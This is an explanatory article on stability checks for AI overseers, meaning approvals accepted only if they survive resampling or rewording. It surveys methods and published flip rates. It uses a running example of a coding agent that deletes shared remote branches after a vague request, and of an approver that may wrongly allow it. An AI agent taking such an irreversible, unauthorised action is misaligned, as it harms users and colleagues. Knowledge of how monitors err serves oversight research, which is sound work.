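# Should an AI overseer's approval count only if it survives small changes? Unstable verdicts as a trigger for escalation

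## What is a stability check on an AI overseer's approval?

A stability check is a rule about when to trust an approval from an AI model. Someone gives the model the same case several times, each time with a fresh random sample or a small change that shouldn't matter, and accepts the approval only if the model keeps giving it. If the verdict changes, they escalate the case, which means sending it to a more expensive or more trusted reviewer, such as a stronger model or a person.

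The model being checked is an overseer, meaning that its verdict decides whether an answer, a piece of content or an action goes through. Some overseers are judges, which score or compare the outputs of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that grade a single answer. Either kind can be given a reference solution for comparison. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) calls them central to today's benchmarking. Other overseers are guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, and action approvers, which allow or block a software agent's actions before the agent takes them.

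### The branch deletion

We use one example throughout. A user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, kept either locally on one person's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues share. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old-looking ones, and issues a command to delete them. An action approver must now allow or block the command.

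The case comes from the incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an action approver. That approver now screens agents' actions by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The right verdict is to block the deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion may be impossible to undo, and the user may have meant only local branches. An approver could easily get this wrong by taking the user's request for some kind of clean-up as consent to this one.

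### The rule in symbols

Let *x* be the whole case as the overseer receives it: its instructions, the user's message and the proposed command. Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be *n* perturbations, meaning small changes that should leave the right verdict where it was (one of them may be no change at all). Write *v*ᵢ = 1 if the overseer approves *t*ᵢ(*x*) and *v*ᵢ = 0 if it refuses, and count the approvals:

*A* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

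Accept *x* if *A* ≥ *k*. Escalate *x* if *A* < *k*.

The strictest setting is *k* = *n*, where a single refusal escalates the case. With *n* = *k* = 5, if an approver allows the branch deletion four times and blocks it once, the deletion is not approved, and a reviewer can ask whether the user meant the shared server. The plain rule also escalates cases with no approvals (*A* = 0), but a builder may add a shortcut that blocks the action outright in those cases, so the reviewer doesn't have to handle them.

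Majority voting also queries the model several times, but unlike a stability check it always returns a verdict, so a three-to-two split in favour and a unanimous five both count as "approve". Suppose the approver wrongly allows the branch deletion on 60 per cent of queries, and its errors are independent from one query to the next. A single query lets the deletion through 60 per cent of the time. A majority of five lets it through 68 per cent of the time, because voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely. A stability check that requires five approvals out of five lets it through only 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵) and sends the other 92 per cent of attempts to a reviewer.

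Requiring five approvals out of five also sends some harmless actions to a reviewer. If the approver allows a harmless action on 95 per cent of queries, it will approve all five only 77 per cent of the time, so nearly a quarter of such requests are escalated unnecessarily. This arithmetic also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the approver misreads a harmful request in the same way every time, it will almost always approve it, and five queries will catch no more than one would.

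### What changes between queries

Stability checks rest on the assumption that if a model is confident, its outputs should stay stable, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. There are several ways to test this.

| Perturbation | What changes | In the branch example |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing in the input; chance varies the output | The approver receives the identical request five times |
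| Rewording the instruction | The overseer's own directions | "Block irreversible actions the user did not authorise" becomes "Allow an irreversible action only if the user authorised it" |
| Rewording the item | The wording of what the overseer judges | `git push origin --delete old-login` becomes `git push origin :old-login`, which has the same effect |
| Reordering | The sequence of the parts | The branch names, or the approver's rules, come in another order |
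| Reformatting | Layout only | Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation appear around the command |

Resampling works because a language model draws each successive piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero the model takes the most likely piece each time, so repeating the question reveals little, although a change in wording or order can still alter the verdict. Resampling and rewording also test for different kinds of uncertainty, which Liu and colleagues call "prediction uncertainty" (variation across repeated samples) and "input uncertainty" (sensitivity to the prompt). Their example of a method for input uncertainty is SPUQ, which paraphrases the prompt or adds dummy tokens to it and then measures how similar the responses remain.

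Dev and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, built a software library that generates most of these perturbations for judges. It duplicates items, paraphrases them, and changes their spacing and indentation. It also writes longer and shorter versions with the same content to test whether a judge rewards length itself. As a control, the library rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules, which should make a reliable judge change its verdict. This control matters because an approver that allows everything would get a perfect score on any stability check.

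When an overseer's job is to decide what a user consented to, rewording the user's request can change the correct verdict. "Tidy up the old branches" is a fair paraphrase of the request in the example, but "Delete the old branches from the server" adds the authorisation that was missing, so an overseer would be right to change its verdict. Replacing a command with an exactly equivalent one is safer than paraphrasing the user.

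### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor comes from pattern recognition, the field that taught machines to sort characters and images into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto restate it in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the classifier rejects a case if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold *T*, and the case goes to a more sophisticated procedure, such as manual classification. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision, where *c* denotes the penalty for a rejection relative to that for a mistake. The classifier answers yes when the probability of yes exceeds 1 − *c*, answers no when it falls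 below *c*, and otherwise rejects the case. At *c* = 0.2, the probability of yes must exceed 80 per cent for the classifier to answer yes.

A stability check uses the fraction *A*/*n* in place of Chow's probability that approval is right. Chow's proof of optimality assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Fumera and colleagues showed that when the probabilities are estimated, a single threshold can fall short of the best trade-off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. A check that requires an approval to survive five queries but accepts a refusal after one would loosely resemble that proposal.

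*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that grew out of Chow's and describes a model with a reject option as a function that returns either a prediction or the symbol ∅, for rejection. In this scheme a stability check is a "dependent rejector", one that uses the predictor's output to decide whether to trust it. Builders can add a dependent rejector to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on. The survey also separates ambiguous cases, where the model cannot tell the classes apart, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in its training data. Unstable verdicts are a natural sign of ambiguity. It is less clear whether they also indicate novelty, since a model may get an unfamiliar case wrong in the same way each time.

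*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) brought repeated sampling from language models into wide use. Wang and colleagues had a model work through each problem up to 40 times, with some randomness in the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. The method is majority voting and always returns an answer. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The stability check turns that suggestion into a decision rule.

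The closest precedent for a stability check is a rule for language models that judge other models' answers. While testing models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues found that these judges often favoured an answer because of its position. For the first turn of each question, they generated two similar answers with GPT-3.5 and showed them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65.0 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 per cent and Claude-v1 in 23.8 per cent. These models are long obsolete, and the test was hard because the answers were similar enough that people would sometimes struggle to tell them apart. The remedy still applies. The judge is called twice with the order swapped, and an answer wins only if it is preferred both times; otherwise the result is a tie.

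This is a stability check with *n* = *k* = 2 and reordering as the perturbation. A judge that always picks the first answer can never produce a winner under this check, and a judge that picks at random will declare any given answer the winner a quarter of the time instead of half. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), researchers have widely adopted the swap when they use judges to produce training signals for other models. *Amulet* (2025), a study of judges on long conversations, counts a judgement as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. None of these uses escalates anything. A tie in MT-Bench is a final result, whereas a tie from an action approver would mean that someone else has to review the action.

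When Zheng and colleagues put three worked examples into the judge's prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0 to 77.5 per cent. They still kept the original prompt, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". That warning applies to every later version of the stability check.

### The measures

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 requests to an action approver, 40 are harmful and 960 are harmless. The stability check accepts 900, including 4 harmful ones, and escalates the remaining 100.

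A false approval is an approval of something the overseer should have refused, such as the branch deletion. The rate here is 4 out of the 40 cases that should have been refused, or 10 per cent. Anthropic calls this the false-negative rate, because it treats "dangerous" as the positive finding. The rate depends heavily on the denominator, since the same 4 cases are less than half a per cent of everything the check accepted.

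A false refusal is the opposite mistake, for example when the approver blocks the deletion of a remote branch that the user named and asked to delete. Anthropic calls this a false positive. Under the plain rule, a false refusal by the overseer only adds a case to the reviewer's queue, and it becomes final if the reviewer also refuses.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without escalation, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 per cent. Fumera and colleagues pair it with accuracy on those cases, here 896 out of 900. Neither figure means much alone, since a system can avoid making any false approvals by escalating everything.

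Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces. Raw agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. The correction for chance is larger for an approver that allows nearly everything. If two runs over the same 100 requests each approve 95 and agree on 92, only one of the five requests refused in each run is refused in both. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16.

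Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters* that Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters by counting agreeing pairs. If five queries about a request split four to one, six of the ten pairs of verdicts agree, so the request scores 0.6 before the correction for chance. That correction pools all the raters' verdicts, which suits repeated samples from one overseer because the order of the runs doesn't matter. It suits a panel of different models less well, because some may be more lenient than others.

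AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the score is the number of approvals out of five, an AUROC of 0.8 means a randomly chosen correct approval scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 80 per cent of the time, with ties counting as half.

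Expected calibration error asks whether confidence matches the actual rate of being right. The recipe in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes it out, with *N* here for the number of predictions:

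ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Suppose an approver issues 100 approvals. It gives 60 of them with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 90 per cent of those are right. It gives the other 40 with an average confidence of 70 per cent, and half of those are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

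An overseer can have a high AUROC but poor calibration. If approvals that survive five queries out of five are right 80 per cent of the time, and those that survive four are right 60 per cent, the counts overstate how reliable the approvals are but still rank the cases usefully. Choosing *k* requires only that ranking and some labelled cases to show how many errors each value of *k* lets through.

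## How is the instability of a verdict measured?

Suppose a tester gives the branch-deletion case to an action approver ten times without changing anything, and the approver allows the deletion nine times. The tester then sends ten reworded versions, and the approver allows six. The drop suggests that rewording affects the verdict, but some of it may be due to chance, since one of the first ten verdicts differed from the rest even though the input was identical.

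Researchers have several ways to turn such results into a score. Most come from work on question answering, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. An overseer's verdict is usually one of two words, which makes some of these methods much simpler.

### Counting disagreement

The simplest score is the share of query pairs that get different verdicts. Ten identical queries make 45 pairs. If nine approve and one refuses, the refusal differs from each of the nine approvals, so the score is 9 out of 45, or 20 per cent. For an overseer that approves a case with probability *p*, the expected score is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the overseer always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum of one half when approval and refusal are equally likely.

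In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same. They tested judges that read a written policy and label an agent's behaviour safe or unsafe, running each prompt three times at temperature zero and comparing the runs in pairs. The verdicts disagreed in 6.8 per cent of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so temperature zero does not guarantee a repeatable verdict.

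An overall flip rate doesn't show which verdicts flipped. In the earlier example of an approver that allows 95 of 100 requests in each of two runs, the runs agreed on 92 requests but kappa was only 0.16. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa when it reports agreement between human labellers, and uses measures that are less sensitive to this imbalance. One of them, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, which would give the approver 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84.

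The low kappa still matters for an overseer, because the second run reversed only about 4 per cent of the first run's approvals but 80 per cent of its refusals. Testers should therefore report flip rates for approvals and refusals separately.

### Semantic entropy

Counting works when outputs are easy to match. Free-text answers are harder, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

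1. Sample *M* answers to the same question.
2. Use a second model to judge whether one answer follows from another. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Let *p*ₖ be the share of answers in group *k*, and calculate the entropy over the groups:

*U* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The score is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers scatter. With a yes/no verdict there are at most two groups, so the formula reduces to

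*U* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of approvals. Using natural logarithms, ten approvals out of ten give 0, nine give 0.33 and six give 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

For such verdicts, entropy adds no information to the number of approvals. It ranks cases by stability in the same order as the size of the majority does, and it doesn't show which verdict the majority gave, because one approval out of ten scores the same as nine. A stability check has to treat those two cases differently, so it should keep the number of approvals. Semantic entropy could still be useful for measuring how much the reasons behind the verdicts vary. If an approver allows the branch deletion five times on five different readings of the user's request, the verdicts are unanimous but the reasons fall into five groups.

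### SPUQ

A model that is confidently wrong tends to repeat its answer when someone asks again. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, tried to expose such errors by changing the input as well as drawing new samples. Their algorithm starts with a prompt *x*₀ and a temperature *T*₀:

1. Make *k* altered versions of the prompt. This can mean paraphrasing it, adding dummy tokens such as blank lines or extra question marks, or replacing the system message (the model's standing instructions) with a similar one. The temperature can change too.
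2. Send the original and all the altered versions to the model, and collect the answers *y*₀, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ.
3. Measure how similar the original answer is to each of the others, and take a weighted average:

*c* = Σᵢ *s*(*y*₀, *y*ᵢ) *w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Here *s* is a similarity score and the sums run from *i* = 1 to *k*. The weight *w*ᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a paraphrase that differs more from the original counts for less. Another version of the last step averages the confidence that the model states for each answer.

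With a yes/no verdict, *s* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so *c* is the weighted share of altered prompts that reproduce the original verdict. For example, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No", with a likelihood of 92 per cent. Two of four paraphrases produced "Yes" and two produced "No", so the confidence score was 0.50.

Gao and colleagues cut expected calibration error by about half on average across five models from the GPT and PaLM families. The benefit levelled off at around five altered prompts. These models are old, and the prompts were short questions, far simpler than a prompt containing an approver's instructions and an agent's command history.

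### Inv-Entropy

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, offer a mathematical reason for perturbing inputs. Picture the right answer as a landscape with contour lines. Moving along a contour changes the input but leaves the right answer where it was. If the model's output changes along that path, its own contours must run in a different direction. For small random steps of size σ along the true contour, Song and colleagues prove that

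Var(model's output) / σ² ≈ |*g*|² sin² θ

where *g* is the gradient of the model's output, meaning the direction and steepness of its fastest rise, and θ is the angle between *g* and the gradient of the right answer.

The variance is zero when the two gradients point the same way (θ = 0) and when they point in exactly opposite directions (θ = 180°). In the second case, the model's output falls wherever the right answer rises. The lemma therefore supports treating instability as a sign of trouble, but it doesn't guarantee that a stable output is right.

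The method built on this idea works backwards from answers to questions. It estimates how varied the wordings are that could have led to a given answer:

1. Paraphrase the question (nine times in the main experiments) and ask each version several times.
2. Build a table *P*ₓ of the similarities between wordings, and a table *P*ᵧ of the similarities between answers. Divide each row by its total, so that its entries work as probabilities.
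3. Multiply the tables as *P*ᵧ*P*ₓ. This describes a random walk that steps from one answer to a similar answer, and then from that answer's wording to a similar wording.
4. Take the probability *q*ᵢ that a walk starting from answer *i* ends at wording *i*, and calculate *H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ.
5. Repeat the calculation with random draws from the repeated answers, and average the results.

The score is not very informative when the output is a yes or a no. Suppose five wordings are all 0.9 similar to one another, and two verdicts count as fully similar if they match and not at all similar if they don't. A unanimous result gives *H* = 1.609, while a four-to-one split and a three-to-two split both give 1.622. The score differs between unanimity and a split, but it barely changes with how even the split is, which a simple count would show.

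### Does rewording reveal gaps in knowledge?

Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that more knowledge would not remove, such as the many valid ways to phrase an answer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps or flaws in what the model has learned. Gao and colleagues hold that resampling captures aleatoric uncertainty and perturbation captures epistemic uncertainty. Song and colleagues repeat this distinction, as do Wang and Zhang.

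Part of the claim is simply arithmetic. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of approval under wording *i*, and let *p̄* be the average over the wordings. The total variance of a verdict then splits in two:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ

The average on the right is the randomness that remains when the wording is fixed, which resampling measures. The variance is the difference that wording makes. In the Jay-Z example, the probabilities of "Yes" under the five wordings were 0.08, 0.83, 0.03, 0.94 and 0.05, assuming all the remaining likelihood went to the opposite answer. The total variance is 0.237, of which 0.070 comes from chance within wordings and 0.167 from differences between them, so resampling the original question would have missed most of the instability.

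It is harder to justify calling that second part a gap in knowledge, because a judge can be sensitive to things unrelated to knowledge. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open-weight judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the same prompt changed no verdicts, but swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, even though the judges had the same information both times. Rewording can also expose vagueness in the request. If "clean up old branches" leaves open whether the user meant the shared server, the approver could not settle the question by knowing more.

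Resampling can also reveal ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a date may guess a different one each time. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it under every wording, and then neither resampling nor rewording reveals the error.

The SPUQ experiments cast some doubt on the claim. Gao and colleagues found that calibration also tended to improve as they raised the sampling temperature, which adds randomness without changing the question. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering overconfident models' scores, however that is done. It is safer to say that resampling measures how repeatable a verdict is, and that rewording also measures how much it depends on the wording.

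### Subtracting the noise floor

Because reworded queries pick up both kinds of variation, their raw flip rate overstates the effect of the wording. Weng and colleagues correct for this with an excess flip rate:

excess = flip rate under rewording − flip rate under exact repetition

The correction can reverse which model appears more sensitive to wording. Under rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9 per cent of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4.3 per cent. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes would have happened without the rewrites. After subtracting such changes for both models, the excess was 1.1 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

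In the branch example, pairing each of the ten original verdicts with each of the ten reworded ones gives 100 pairs, and 42 of them disagree. Among pairs of original verdicts, 20 per cent disagree, so the excess is 22 percentage points.

The baseline can be the same prompt with a neutral note added, rather than an exact repeat. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares biasing cues with this baseline. The odds of a flip were 18.3 times as high with a sentiment cue and 4.7 times as high when the answers changed position. The neutral note controls for the effect of adding any text at all, which an exact repeat would not.

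Subtraction can miss the effect of rewording, however. If an overseer approves with probability *p* under the original wording and *q* under the new one, the expected excess is (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). When *p* = 0.5, the excess is zero whatever the value of *q*. When rewording makes the overseer's more common verdict even more common, the excess is negative. Testers should therefore also compare the approval rates directly.

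### Testing whether the difference is real

The excess of 22 points rests on only 20 calls, and Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. The 20 verdicts include 15 approvals and 5 refusals. If the wording made no difference, any 10 of them were equally likely to end up in the original group. There are 184,756 ways to choose those 10, and 56,056 of them divide the refusals at least as unevenly as the observed split of one and four. Dividing the second number by the first gives a *p*-value of about 0.30, whereas researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

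Ten calls of each kind are therefore too few to show whether rewording had an effect. The same approval rates of 90 and 60 per cent would give a *p*-value of about 0.065 with 20 calls each and 0.015 with 30 each.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extend this logic to free text. Their method, Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis, has four steps:

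1. Draw *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* answers to the altered one.
2. Calculate the similarity between every two original answers, which shows how much the model varies by itself. Then calculate the similarity between each original answer and each answer to the altered prompt.
3. Measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. This distance is the estimated size of the effect.
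4. Shuffle all 2*k* answers, divide them at random into two groups of *k*, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one.

The second step accounts for the noise floor through the similarities among the original answers. Shuffling also requires no further calls to the model being tested.

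The first version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarity scores instead of the answers. The later version explains that this was a mistake because the scores are correlated. Ten answers produce 45 scores, and a single odd answer affects nine of them.

For a yes/no verdict, a tester can set the similarity to 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. In the branch example, this gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. Both this and Fisher's figure, which is twice as large, are weak evidence. Fisher's is larger because that test counts lopsided splits in both directions, while the distance used here is large only when the original group is the more uniform of the two.

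Testing many edits also raises the chance of a false alarm. If five harmless rewordings are each tested at a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.01 and so requires still more calls.

Making 60 calls to decide on one branch deletion is impractical. These tests are better suited to auditing an overseer before deployment, when a tester can pool many cases, as Weng and colleagues did with 200 to 500 per judge. A stability check during operation is simpler because it doesn't have to establish why a verdict changed. An approval that fails one query in five is unstable whether chance or wording caused the change.

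### Which edits preserve the meaning?

All these methods assume that the right verdict stays the same when the input changes. That is usually true when a factual question is paraphrased. But an overseer's policy defines the right verdict, so a small change in its wording can change what it requires. Weng and colleagues treat "must not" and "is prohibited from" as equivalent, but "should avoid" as weaker. They count moving a policy's exceptions to the front as harmless, but not listing the safe conditions before the unsafe ones, because that can change the default when the evidence is borderline.

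To validate their rewrites, they first had software discard any that were identical to the original, differed too much in length or lacked the words for the verdict. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original policy on six points:

- how strong the obligation is
- what the policy covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who bears the burden of proof
- what the default decision is
- how much risk counts as a violation

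A rewrite passed only if all three people agreed that all six points were unchanged. On the first attempt 97 per cent passed, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until those passed too.

This procedure may still overcount unreasonable flips. Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect of any approved edit on three of the four main judges, with excess flip rates of 2.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 6.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Weng and colleagues concede that the move may make a different obligation stand out, and they treat their count of unreasonable flips as an upper limit.

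Automatic paraphrasing is riskier. Song and colleagues propose an algorithm that deletes keywords or replaces them with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, and uses a similarity score to control the result. Such edits may do little harm to a quiz question, but if a user asks an agent to "clean up old local branches", deleting "local" changes what the user authorised while barely changing the sentence.

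Vague criteria are especially easy to change by accident when rephrasing a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa for judges under a fixed prompt and under rephrased ones. Averaged over five judges, kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.26 when they rated the "quality" of a dialogue, but only from 0.89 to 0.69 when they rated whether an answer was grounded in its source. Some of the larger drop may be legitimate, since two descriptions of "quality" can easily mean different things.

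One way to avoid the problem is to make only edits that carry no meaning. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, one test inserts random strings into the prompt. Such edits can't change what a policy requires, as long as they are truly meaningless. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the official-looking details made the policy seem stricter. Trivial edits may also reveal less. Gao and colleagues got better calibration from paraphrasing than from dummy tokens or altered system messages in more than half of their tests.

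A good test also needs edits that *should* change the verdict, like the rule-breaking responses that Dev and colleagues' library generates as a control. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts changed, and at least 99 per cent of those changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. For every judge, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any of the equivalent rewrites, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

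Rauba and colleagues use the same pairing for medical advice. Changing a patient's name should not change the recommendations, but a change in cholesterol or diabetes status that moves the patient into another risk group should. They count how often each kind of edit produces a detectable change, which in a good model happens far more often with the second kind. For the branch deletion, a tester could add a message in which the user names the remote branches and asks the agent to delete them. The approver should then allow the command, so if it still blocks it, its verdict is stable but wrong.

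### How the methods compare

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of three open-ended sets and one multiple-choice set, TruthfulQA. Methods based on repeated sampling generally drew five samples, and SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used the original question plus four paraphrases. The table gives averages over the four models for some of the methods. Higher AUROC and lower calibration error are better.

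| Method | How it works | AUROC, open-ended | Calibration error, open-ended | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model answers once and gives a probability | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups repeated answers by meaning | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Checks the answer for contradictions with repeated samples | 0.78 | 0.15 | – |
| SPUQ | Compares answers to paraphrased questions | 0.78 | 0.14 | – |
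| Inv-Entropy | Compares the similarity of paraphrases with that of answers | 0.76 | 0.12 | – |
| VPD, sampled | The model divides its confidence among several candidate answers, five times | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| SteerConf | Combines stated confidence with its stability under cautious and confident prompts | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| T3 | The model argues for each option before rating them | – | – | 0.86 |

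SPUQ did slightly better than semantic entropy, but SelfCheckGPT matched SPUQ without changing the question. How a method compares the answers seems to matter about as much as whether it perturbs the input. This is further reason to doubt that perturbation detects gaps in knowledge that other methods miss.

Song and colleagues, who invented Inv-Entropy, reported that it had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 0.58 for semantic entropy, using GPT-3.5. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, however, it scored slightly below semantic entropy on average. It had the lowest calibration error of the 11 methods based on repeated or perturbed sampling, but Wang and Zhang put more weight on AUROC because many of those methods produce scores that need rescaling before they can be read as probabilities.

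The multiple-choice results are probably the closest to an overseer's situation, because the possible answers are fixed in advance. Semantic entropy did worst on them of the methods in the table. One likely reason is that five samples give a coarse score. With two possible verdicts, the samples can only split five to nothing, four to one or three to two, so right and wrong answers often get the same score. Another likely reason is that TruthfulQA's questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, which a model may repeat in every sample.

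The methods that did best on multiple choice had the model weigh the options against one another. Similarly, an action approver could write the case for allowing the branch deletion and the case for blocking it, then give each a probability. Wang and Zhang tested question answering rather than oversight, so their ranking of methods may not carry over. Still, their results suggest recording an overseer's stated confidence along with its verdict on each query, since two unanimous approvals can differ in confidence.

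## How often do AI overseers change their verdicts?

Published flip rates run from less than 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers changed, which cases they chose and how they counted flips. When a capable judge answers a yes/no question at temperature zero and nothing relevant changes, it usually reverses no more than a few per cent of its verdicts, though some models reverse more.

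### Asking the same question again

*Jagged Judges*, published by researchers at Meta in August 2026, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google as judges. The models decided whether a response was harmful, whether a remark was toxic, whether a machine had written a passage, and whether an answer to a political question hedged or refused. These questions, applied to six datasets, made seven tasks, each with a yes/no version and a five-point version, for 14 versions in total.

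The researchers took each judge's first verdict as the baseline and then repeated the identical question ten times, with the temperature set to zero for every model that allowed it. Claude 4.6 Opus gave a different verdict from its baseline in 1.1 per cent of trials and Grok-4.1 Reasoning in 11.7 per cent. The nine models averaged 4.9 per cent. The three that reasoned before answering averaged 7.7 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for the other six. A long chain of reasoning may give small variations more chances to grow, but three models are too few to be sure.

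Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found that verdicts changed even less often on more routine questions. Four judges checked 320 texts written for two simulated human-resources tools, one for performance reviews and one for career statements. They answered yes/no questions, such as whether a text kept to a word limit or had a constructive tone. Each judge checked every text 90 times at temperature zero, and on average more than 99 per cent of its answers to a question agreed.

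The judges' stated reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each justification, grouped near-identical evidence, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. When the question was whether a review had at most 200 words, that share was 19 per cent. A judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on another, and answer "yes" both times. When the judge had to find particular skills or project examples in the text, the share was above 90 per cent. For questions about tone and style, it was between 35 and 83 per cent, but these figures are harder to interpret because the strict grouping may have separated two phrasings of the same reason.

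In the branch example, an approver could always allow the deletion but each time give a different count of the branches that would be removed. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify, such as a count.

### Rewording the instruction

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording instructions affected the verdicts of 25 judges, using 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges decided whether a statement was true, rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, and chose the better of two responses. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under another that asked for the same decision. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and the other asked whether it was "accurate".

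Like Weng and colleagues' excess flip rate, the result excludes the disagreement that repetition alone produces. Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing a response and 3.4 on relevance.

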